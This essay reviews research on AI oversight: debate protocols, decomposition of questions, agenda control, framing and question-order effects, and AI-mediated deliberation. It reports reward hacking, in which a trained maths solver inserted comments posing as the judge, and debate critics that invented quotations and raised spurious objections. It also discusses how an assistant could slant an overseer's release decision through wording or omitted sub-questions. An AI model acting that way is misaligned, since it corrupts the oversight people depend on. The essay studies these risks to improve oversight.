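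The protocol has two guarantees. An honest prover can win if she can answer all the sub-questions and her split is *stable*, meaning small errors in the sub-claims are unlikely to change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win against any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, using not much more computation than the prover. This holds even if the prover's split is unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

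Alice has a lot of control over the agenda, since she writes the sub-claims and decides which one to pursue. Bob's only defence is to give good probabilities. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from a false one. The rule in the release case, that three yes answers make the overall answer yes, gets less stable as the list grows. With 300 sub-questions, one wrong yes would be enough to reverse the answer.

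*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the method. Alice still splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob can object that the split is too fragile, and a calculation then settles whether he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues from there. A person judges only the last sub-claim.

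In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the sound research papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the subject. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer could overturn it, and Bob would have little chance of finding it. But he can object that the argument is too fragile, and she loses.

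The chances multiply across levels, so with a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Checking every sub-claim of three such splits would take 99³ human judgments, or almost a million.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately rather than on average. Each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on this class of problems if its only information about human judgment comes from people's answers to questions.

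All of this depends on everyone accepting a rule for combining the answers before the debate starts. Li and colleagues require the rule to give the right answer to the main question whenever the answers to the sub-questions are right. They want people to be able to verify this easily, and the rule can reject any split that is too hard to verify. The assistant's split in the release case doesn't meet this requirement. If people accept the split anyway, as Ought's judges accepted arguments with a gap in them, Alice can answer every sub-question truthfully and still win with a false conclusion. The theorem protects against wrong answers to the sub-questions, but whoever approves the rule still has to notice that these are the wrong sub-questions.

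### What the experiments have tested

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got good results in 2024 with AI debaters that had information the judge lacked. The same year, a different team led by Kenton got more mixed results without that advantage.

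In debate studies, researchers usually choose a question with two possible answers and tell each debater which one to defend. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about one such research programme, describes the human judge's task as answering a two-choice question. Studies like this can show whether an opponent helps a judge choose between given answers, but they do not test disputes about framing, because neither debater can say that the question is wrong or that the best answer is missing.

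*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) kept this design but scored it by how much more an AI gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. On 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the debaters, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method tested. Questioning a single adviser was worse than having the judge decide alone. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke in turn or at the same time made a significant difference. The researchers note that this may be because the problems were easy. Speaking first is probably also less of an advantage when both answers are already given and nobody has to work out how to approach the problem.

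Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate to train a model. They were concerned about *reward hacking*, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. One copy of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems, and another criticised the solutions in at most 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

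Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions included them by the time training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more in practice, because a company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

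The critic had its own ways of exploiting the judge. When there was no word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this sort of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But the 150-word limit also rules out some valid objections that take longer to explain. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level in debates with the normal judge.

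Other work from 2026 gives similarly mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues' review, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on maths and accuracy rose, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues let the solver give any answer but fixed the problems in advance, so their study does not test contested framing either. The critic did start to dispute the wording of the problems, objecting, for example, that one did not say whether the numbers should be real or complex. These objections won some votes but rarely a majority. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because training rewarded it for winning. It is easy to call such objections nitpicking when there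 is an answer key. In the release case, an objection to the word "safe" might also be nitpicking, or it might be the most important thing anyone says in the debate. If the judge's vote is the only reward, the critic will learn to make whichever objections win votes.

All these experiments score a debate by whether the answer or the verdict was right. But Holland and colleagues found that honest debaters are free to select, frame and order true claims. That freedom remains even when the verdict is correct. An overseer could therefore reach the right verdict on one release but come away with a slanted idea of what the tests cover, which might affect how they judge the next release.

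## The view that no question has a neutral form

People who think that no question has a neutral form expect any replacement for a slanted question to be slanted too. Suppose the rival in the release case replaces "Did it pass the agreed tests?" with "Could this model cause severe harm?" Almost any capable model could, so the new question leads to holding the model back about as easily as the old one led to releasing it. People who hold this view would stop looking for a neutral wording and ask who chose the wording, why, and who can object to it.

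Using the overseer's original wording doesn't solve the problem. "Is this model safe to release?" leaves open who has to be safe, how sure the overseer must be, and whether to compare the model with the company's previous one or with releasing nothing. Someone has to settle these points before answering. An assistant that answers the question as it stands settles them without telling the overseer, while one that returns the question leaves the overseer to settle them alone, knowing less about the tests than the assistant does.

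Refusing to restate can also do harm. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses AI to simplify official writing for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. In the European Parliament and United Nations documents the project examined, 92 to 96 percent of sentences needed simplifying. Leaving such text alone shuts some people out of the discussion, but simplifying it changes it. In one example, a male life expectancy of 76.8 years became a statement that baby boys could expect to live 77 years, which is easier to read but slightly changes the figure.

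### The cafeteria argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler are the best-known defenders of the claim that someone always shapes the choice. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food in the way that is best for customers, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to give them what they would have picked on their own.

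That last option may not be neutral, because if the order affects what people take, they may have no settled preference for the director to follow. Sunstein and Thaler also give a medical example. Patients are far more likely to agree to a risky procedure if they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead, and it is hard to say which answer shows what they really want. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that whoever arranges the options can't avoid influencing the choice, and should try to make people better off while leaving them free to choose something else.

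An assistant has the same problem when it orders its sub-questions. It could shuffle them, which would rule out a bad motive for the order, but the overseer would still read one of them first.

Critics mostly accept that some influence is unavoidable but dispute what follows. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who see an important difference between persuading people with facts and valid arguments and taking advantage of their inattention. That difference would remain even if all persuasion shaped choices to some extent. An assistant that has to choose some wording need not choose the one the overseer is most likely to approve without scrutiny.

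A critic in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* objects that calling paternalism inevitable itself frames the question. Sunstein and Thaler ask readers to replace the question of whether to be paternalistic, which they call less interesting, with the question of how to choose among the possible kinds of influence. A reader who accepts this replacement no longer has a chance to reject paternalism.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, try to defend a narrower claim. They agree that paternalism is avoidable, because the director could arrange the food without trying to improve anyone's diet. They then imagine Carolyn, a manager who can predict what customers will take under any layout, including the existing one. When a customer accuses her of manipulation, she replies that she has to choose some layout and will know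 the effects of any she chooses. The customers get her fired. Staff who know nothing about behaviour then happen to lay the food out in nearly the same way, and James, an expert like Carolyn, takes over and leaves the layout alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that any complaint the customers have against Carolyn applies equally to James.

In this argument, control over people's behaviour comes from being able to predict it. An assistant that can't predict how an overseer will react can fairly say that it only kept the original wording. That defence weakens as assistants get better at predicting reactions, and the systems that most need oversight will probably predict them well.

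The comparison is imperfect, though, because the cafeteria staff arranged the food by accident, whereas the overseer chose the original question. Ivanković and Moles hold that an arrangement gains nothing merely because nobody has modified it. But the overseer has the authority to decide what to ask, which is a reason to keep the original question in view even if it isn't neutral.

Even if no wording is neutral, some may be better than others. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that an AI system takes some position on every political topic, even by doing nothing, but that developers can still bring it closer to neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a test of methods for doing this on nine language models and 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer scored 100 percent for safety but did poorly on usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views kept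 fairness high but risked overloading people with information, as an assistant might if it offered five wordings of every question.

### Preferences and facts

Levine and Plott, whose agenda led the flying club to the kind of fleet the two wanted, went further with an ethical argument. Anyone who accuses someone of manipulating a group assumes that the group wanted something else. If a group has no preference apart from the procedure it uses to decide, there may be no preference to subvert.

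This view fits the board whose majority preferences form a cycle. It is hard to say that the board had a preference, so a chair who gets a full release by choosing the order of votes has not overridden one.

This view fits other cases less well. At the banquet and the flying club, an option that would have beaten every other in a head-to-head majority vote lost because of the agenda. Levine and Plott could answer that a head-to-head vote is just another procedure. But in Ali and colleagues' example, the setter leaves the group with a policy that every voter likes less than the original one, so the group's preference between the two is clear without any voting procedure.

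The argument fails for questions of fact. Prices will rise or they won't, however the central bank's board votes on the question. If one agenda leads the board to say yes and another leads it to say no, one of those answers is wrong. Equivalent agendas also gave opposite verdicts in the contract case, so one of those verdicts is wrong too.

If people can later check the answer to a question of fact, they can compare two wordings by how often each leads to the right answer, even if neither wording is neutral. Questions of preference have no such test. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) draws a similar line between problems with a checkable answer and problems where people legitimately disagree about values. Flechtner argues that good deliberation on the second kind should leave people with a shared understanding of why they disagree, even if they never agree on what to do.

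The question "Is this model safe to release?" combines fact and preference. Whether the model could help a beginner make a weapon is a question of fact, while how much risk to accept for its benefits is a matter of preference. Whether the model exceeds a danger threshold also depends on a preference, though it looks purely factual, because somebody set the threshold by deciding how much danger to tolerate. An overseer who answers that sub-question correctly accepts this decision, perhaps without thinking about it, and no later measurement could show that the threshold was wrong.

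### The Habermas Machine

Public deliberation is a good place to examine these arguments because researchers have already used AI there to draft statements on behalf of groups. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

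The groups usually had five members. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members ranked those statements, privately criticised the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

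To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement.

The researchers also measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. After AI mediation, the gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, meaning that groups became less divided. It did not change when people only read one another's opinions. Minority opinions made up 29 percent of the total on average but got a weight of about 36 percent in the revised statements. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

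A language model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The participants did not choose any of them. The team also held an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent.

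Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted group statements could explain such shifts and found no significant link. But they could not check whether the questions had an effect, since every group got the same ones. Asking whether prison sentences for violent crime should be shorter might have moved opinion on prisons differently. Participants could criticise the AI's statement in as much detail as they liked, but they had no way to ask to discuss something else.

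### Defences and critiques of AI mediation

Several of the same researchers defended AI mediation in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the rule for counting the simulated votes is explicit, so organisers can change it, for example to give minorities more weight. Participants could also see the ranking the system predicts for them and correct its mistakes. They concede that people may feel poorly represented by all the candidate statements, even if the count is fair. The original system's only step to make those statements diverse was to remove exact duplicates. It therefore had a monopoly on proposals, like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, although the members' critiques weakened that monopoly.

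For larger groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a form of decomposition. The system would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements ten tables at a time, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. They might also want to know who assigned them to their tables, since Plott and Merlob could steer a vote by choosing who sat on which subcommittee.

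*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI could summarise thousands of contributions that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators, but acknowledges that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. People may also not want the help. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they had not seen what an AI would write.

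Restating someone's opinion can have drawbacks even when the aim is to help. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups with senior and junior members. In one version of the study, an AI reworded the juniors' private messages and posted them to the group. The juniors felt less ownership of what they had said, and the results suggest that rewording can also make people feel less safe speaking up. The juniors were more satisfied when the AI posted its own counterarguments, but the seniors often discounted those.

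Flechtner's criticism is based on 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. These were about as respectful and well argued as human deliberation, but the agents' initial views were roughly a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's usually move closer together. This is evidence against replacing the participants with AI, but it is less relevant to a system that drafts statements for people to criticise. Flechtner accepts AI as a tool for human deliberation.

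### What accountability would require

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, sums up several critiques of the Habermas Machine. According to these critiques, people's approval of a group statement is not enough. They must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions, and to contest and change the result. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of the statement to the contributions behind it. Since similar wording doesn't prove that a contribution influenced a clause, the system would also remove the contribution, generate the statement again and check whether the clause changed.

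In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them care most about access for disabled people. The draft of the group's statement mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were central to the 12 people's argument. One of them challenges the clause, gets three alternative wordings and picks one. The group would still have to ratify the final statement. Nobody has tested the full framework yet, and Zaghouani warns that such features can end up being only for show if the institution ignores people's objections.

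All this happens after someone has chosen the topic. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* proposes that researchers open the framing itself to discussion, so that the people they consult can help set the agenda.

An overseer would need similar safeguards. The original question would have to stay visible, so that the final report answers "Is this model safe to release?" and doesn't just state "It passed the agreed tests." The assistant would have to explain each change, for example by saying that the reports contain only test results. The overseer, and preferably someone outside the company, would need the right to reject a restatement or add a missing sub-question before the decision. Someone would still have to notice when a wording is bad, though nobody would have to find a neutral one.

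### Where the three views disagree

The lack of a neutral wording hardly matters if overseers give nearly the same answer to every reasonable wording of a question. But if small changes often reverse their answers, whoever writes the questions has a great deal of power, and a debate will help only if the judge can disregard the wording. The theorems about committees can't show how much wording affects people's answers, because they take people's judgments as fixed.

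People also disagree about whether AI systems shift conclusions this way in practice. Those who think the agenda sets the outcome would expect an assistant's choices to add up to a consistent push, whether or not anyone intended it. Supporters of decomposition and debate expect separate judges and rival systems to catch most of it. Those who think no question is neutral expect some slant even from an honest assistant, but they can't infer its size or direction from that view alone.

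The hardest disagreement to settle is whether safeguards work when nobody knows the right wording. The release case has no answer key, so an opponent might attack a good restatement as easily as a bad one. Accountability has a similar weakness. An assistant could show the original question, give a sensible reason for every change and invite objections, and the overseer could still approve the wrong sub-questions.

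## How far wording and splitting move human judges

Since the 1940s, pollsters and psychologists have tested how much the form of a question matters by randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing their answers. Most participants were students or members of the public, and none had to decide whether to release an AI model, but the results still give a rough idea of how easily a question's form might sway an overseer.

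### The same facts in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

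The programmes are identical in both versions. Yet 72 percent of the 152 people in the first group chose the sure outcome, compared with 22 percent of the 155 in the second. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, but losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600.

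The effect is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a significant effect in 31. The pooled effect was 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original 1.13. If people are about evenly divided overall, that means a gap of nearly 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries. A 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers by the psychologist Anton Kühberger, which covered many other problems of this type, found an average effect of only 0.31. A 2018 reanalysis of the same papers, which tried to correct for selective publication, estimated the average at 0.52.

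One objection was that readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions would not be equivalent. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this with more precise wording and still found the effect. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, raise the broader problem that most of the effects Klein's team retested depend on a single story or question. Repeating them in 36 places shows that they work on many people, but not that they work in other stories. When Monin and Oppenheimer tried an effect of their own in 16 situations, it was strong in some and absent in others.

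### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In an American survey that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 percent of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent of a second group said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 35 of their 36 samples.

Other surveys found less consistent effects. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average gap between "forbid" and "allow" was large but varied so much that some new experiments should be expected to show the opposite effect. In their own 12 experiments, Dutch readers rated a text using 13 pairs of opposites, such as "clear" and "unclear". Only five pairs showed an effect that held across the experiments. For one of these pairs, readers rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale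 of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was rather than how personal. But the effect typically varied by more than that from one experiment to the next.

A possible explanation, suggested in Hippler and Schwarz's *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), is that some people have no strong view and say no to both questions because they don't want to forbid the speeches or to endorse allowing them. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) concludes that both wordings measure the same attitudes equally well, but that people translate those attitudes into yes or no differently depending on the wording. If so, the wording changes the recorded answer without changing anyone's opinion, much as agenda control does.

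People are somewhat inclined to agree with a statement whatever it says. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews an experiment in which 59.6 percent of people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. When the statement blamed social conditions instead, only 43.2 percent disagreed. Changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally made little difference, but naming a real alternative to X often made a large difference, perhaps because it changed the choice.

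### Stressing a different consideration

The disease problem is an example of what political scientists call *equivalency framing*, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to one consideration rather than another, as when a question about an extremist rally mentions free speech or the risk of violence. People who change their answer are clearly inconsistent under equivalency framing, but not necessarily under emphasis framing, because they may have overlooked something relevant the first time.

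In a 1974 experiment, 65.8 percent of Americans surveyed said they would allow someone to speak in their community against churches and religion. When the question was whether they would allow the person "the freedom to speak", 71.7 percent said they would. The extra words add no information but remind people of a value they may hold.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022). Adding "freedom" raised support by 2.8 percentage points in the United States and by 3.5 to 8.0 points in samples from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It had no significant effect in the other six countries. The effect tended to be larger where people valued freedom more, though 11 countries provide only limited evidence for this. Support also had little room to rise, because 79 to 94 percent of people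 in each country would allow the speech without the extra word.

A restatement that appeals to an overseer's values may therefore change the answer only if the overseer holds those values and hasn't already applied them to the question. "Should we withhold this model from patients who could benefit?" might move someone who cares about patients but was thinking only about test scores.

### One decision as two

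People can also make worse choices when a decision arrives in pieces. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then choose in each:

- **First decision:** a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.
- **Second decision:** a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

When people made two separate choices, 73 percent took the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent made the opposite choices, which give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so are better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

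Splitting a gamble into stages had a similar effect. In one game, players had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could take either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 percent chose the $30. Other people chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These options have the same overall odds and payoffs as those in the two-stage game, but only 42 percent chose the $30. People in the first group seem to have treated the $30 as certain, although they had a 75 percent chance of not reaching the second stage.

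An overseer could likewise forget how doubtful the assumption is in a question that begins "Assuming the safeguards hold".

### What people miss on a list

Engineers use a *fault tree* to list the ways a system could fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated how often the cause would fall under each branch.

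Some people got a tree of possible causes with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved the probability of those causes into "all other problems". Based on the estimates from the full tree, that branch should have risen from about 8 percent to about 47 percent, but people gave it only 14 percent. They mostly divided the missing probability among the other branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics did better but still gave "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have.

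This is strong evidence that an overseer may not notice a missing sub-question. Adding "Is there any other reason for concern?" to the assistant's list would probably help only a little, because the people with the shortened tree had a branch for that purpose.

Surveys show the same weakness with opinions. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, people said what they would most prefer in a job. When they chose from a list of five answers, 59.1 percent picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered in their own words, only 21.3 percent gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60 percent gave answers that fit none of the five categories, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Yet almost everyone who saw the list accepted one of its options. Even a better list, based on people's own answers, did not remove the differences. Likewise, an overseer who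 is offered only full release or holding the model back might choose one without asking about a limited release.

### Listing the parts

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of this *unpacking effect*, the rise in a possibility's judged probability when its parts are listed separately. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description, A, has some amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than the alternative B is:

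P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A usually raises its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid.

Suppose an overseer has to judge whether a model will cause a serious incident within a year. "A serious incident" has a support of 2 and "no serious incident" has a support of 8, so the judged probability is 2/10, or 20 percent. The assistant then asks about an incident caused by misuse, by a security breach, or by anything else. If these parts have supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, their total is 3 and the probability rises to 3/11, or 27 percent. The assistant could instead try to lower the probability by listing ways the year might pass safely. If that raised the support for "no serious incident" from 8 to 12, the probability of an incident would fall to 2/14, or 14 percent. Neither change reflects new evidence, and the overseer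 may never notice that the estimate has shifted.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73. Splitting unnatural causes raised their total from 32 to 53 percent, so the parts of both categories added up to 126 percent.

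Naming examples within a single question raises probability estimates much less reliably than asking for a separate estimate of each part and adding them up. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, made no difference to the judged probability of dying from disease. Naming unusual examples lowered it, apparently because people thought about those diseases instead of more common ones. An overseer is therefore more likely to overestimate a danger after giving a separate probability for each of its parts than after reading a list of examples. A list of far-fetched examples could make the danger seem smaller.

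### The categories on offer

The number of categories can affect judged probabilities even if the list is complete. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses a similar idea as a formula, in which a judged probability is a weighted average of the equal share and the support for the event. The table assumes that the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of an incident and that the overseer gives one quarter of the weight to equal shares.

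| Categories offered | Equal share for incidents | Judged chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Incident; no incident | 50% | 20% |
| Four kinds of incident; no incident | 80% | 27.5% |
| Incident; four kinds of safe outcome | 20% | 12.5% |

Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies, including one on leading experts in decision analysis, who often ask other people for probabilities in their work. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (2005), Fox, Ratner and Lieb found a similar pattern when people divided money between recipients or chose from a menu. The grouping had less effect on people with relevant experience or strong preferences.

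Wording alone may suggest different categories. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" brings to mind two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" brings to mind seven, although the questions mean the same thing. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people's estimates leaned towards one half for the first wording and one seventh for the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, supported the effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

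### The order of the questions

In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters to send news home. Among those first asked whether a communist country should let in American reporters, the figure was 73 percent. The earlier question seems to have reminded people to apply the same rule to both sides.

When Klein and colleagues retested this, mostly with North Korea as the other country, the effect was significant in only 13 of the 36 samples. Individual samples were often too small to detect it, but the pooled effect was clear at 0.30 standard deviations, or a gap of at most about 15 percentage points. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, tested this effect and one other with 25,640 people in 12 countries. People with more education were no less susceptible to either.

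Many other tests have found no effect of question order, and according to Kalton and Schuman, this is common even when the questions are closely related. They describe two cases where a specific question changed the answers to a general one that followed it, but asking the general question first did not change the answers to the specific one. This asymmetry is a reason for an overseer to judge the whole release both before and after reading the sub-questions.

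The order of the answer options usually matters less. In one set of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, putting an option first raised its share by around 2 percentage points. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. People tended to favour the last option they heard, especially when the question was hard to understand.

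A more worrying example involves a simple fact, a family's income. In one version of a telephone survey, interviewers asked whether it was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, until the person said no. In another, they started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share of families reporting at least $15,000 was 37.5 percent when the amounts went up and 63.7 percent when they went down. These questions form a nested agenda, one of the exceptions to Dietrich's theorem about committees, and anyone who knew their income and answered consistently would give the same result in either order. People may stop early or answer without much thought, and an overseer with a long list of sub-questions may do the same.

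### When a new question works better

The original question is not necessarily the best one. Kalton and Schuman describe a British study of the question "What proportion of your evening viewing time do you spend watching news programmes?" Very few of the 246 people who answered knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out. In another study, people remembered more of their health problems when the interviewer lengthened a question without adding content, perhaps because the extra words gave them time to think.

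An assistant can also help by making it easier for people to admit they don't know. When interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, 30 percent of people gave an opinion. Offering "no opinion" as an answer cut that to 10 percent or less. An overseer who can only say yes or no may likewise give an opinion on something they know little about.

Splitting a question can also make answers more accurate. Suppose someone has to guess how much coffee a country drinks in a year. A direct guess might easily be wrong by a factor of 10. They could instead estimate the population, the share of people who drink coffee and the amount each coffee drinker has in a year, then multiply. If each of the three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3), because some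 of the errors cancel out. But if all three are too high by a factor of 2, the product will be 8 times too high.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested when splitting a question improves people's estimates, using 10 problems and 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse. They had found the same pattern in earlier studies, where splitting helped with nine problems involving very large, uncertain quantities but not with six others. Splitting may therefore help an overseer answer "How many people could this model harm?" but worsen their answer to a question they could already answer fairly well.

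### Rival wordings, discussion and expertise

Most framing experiments show each person only one version of a question. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that politics rarely works this way, because opponents usually offer their own frame. In their surveys, Americans who heard only about free speech or only about public safety before a question about an extremist rally tended to shift toward the answer that frame favored. Those who heard both were more likely to answer in line with their own principles.

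Discussion can have a similar effect. In 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article about campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article changed opinions, even when readers talked only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions, and ten days later it had faded among the other participants too. In 2004, Druckman found that competing descriptions and mixed discussion groups could also weaken or remove effects like the one in the disease problem, where the two versions are logically equivalent.

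These results support the hope that a rival AI system could protect an overseer from a slanted question, but there is an important limit. In 2007, Dennis Chong and Druckman tested competing frames on urban growth and an extremist rally, and found that the more persuasive frame usually won, even if people heard the weaker one more often. They counted a frame as persuasive if other people had found it effective, which doesn't make it correct. Competition therefore changed the effect of framing without removing it. In a later study, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest. A rival's objection would therefore help more if the overseer read it alongside the assistant's question.

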